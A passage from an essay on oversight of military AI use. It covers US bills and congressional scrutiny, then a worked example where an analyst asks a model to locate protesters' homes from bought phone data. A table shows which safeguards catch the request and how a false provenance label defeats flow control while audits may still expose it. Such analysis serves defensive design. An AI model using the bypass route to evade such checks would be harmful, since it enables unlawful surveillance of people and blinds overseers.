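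Other proposals would have gone further on records. The *SAM AI Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, lists "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" among the high-consequence uses of AI for which the Pentagon would need documentation and audit mechanisms. The Arms Control Association considers the Senate committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* describes a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would protect whistleblowers. This could especially help establish intent, since an employee who heard the order may know that a supposedly accidental collection of American data was deliberate.

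Someone also has to read the records. The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, have signalled that they will examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. But late in 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. A developer with evidence of misuse might therefore have to discuss a congressional request with the same administration that the request is about.

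### The location file, layer by layer

In this example, the military command has all these safeguards. An analyst uploads the file bought from the broker and asks the model to list the address where each phone spends most nights. The real purpose is to find out where thousands of protesters live. The table shows how the safeguards handle the request, first when the file has its true label and then after the data office has falsely labelled it "recovered from a foreign service".

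| Layer | With the true label | With the false label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Someone wants home addresses for phones in the US | The same |
| Account history | The account earlier asked which phones were near a protest | The same |
| Verified identity | The user is an analyst at the command | The same |
| Flow control | The file was bought, so the software refuses the request | The file is apparently recovered, so the request goes ahead |
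| Attestation | The approved classifier and flow-control software are running | The same |
| Approval record | None, because the software has already refused | A supervisor approved the search as counter-intelligence |
| Outside audit | The refused request is in the log | The broker's invoice matches the file |

If the label is correct, flow control stops the request even if the classifier gives it a low score. The analyst didn't have to disclose the purchase, because the data office had recorded it before the analyst opened the file.

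The false label defeats flow control, and the supervisor's approval makes the request look more legitimate. Attestation detects no problem because the software is working as designed. The best remaining clue is the account's history. An analyst trying to find out which officials a foreign service could locate would probably start with the officials' phones rather than with everyone who had been near a protest. A reviewer who can read the logs therefore has a reason to ask questions, but not proof, because the foreign service might have been interested in the protest too.

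The invoice proves that the office bought the file. Its date, the number of phones and the area covered all match the file, and the broker has a copy that the command can't alter. The auditor can ask why the office labelled the file as recovered. If the command paid through a secret account that the auditor has no right to see, the false label will probably stand.
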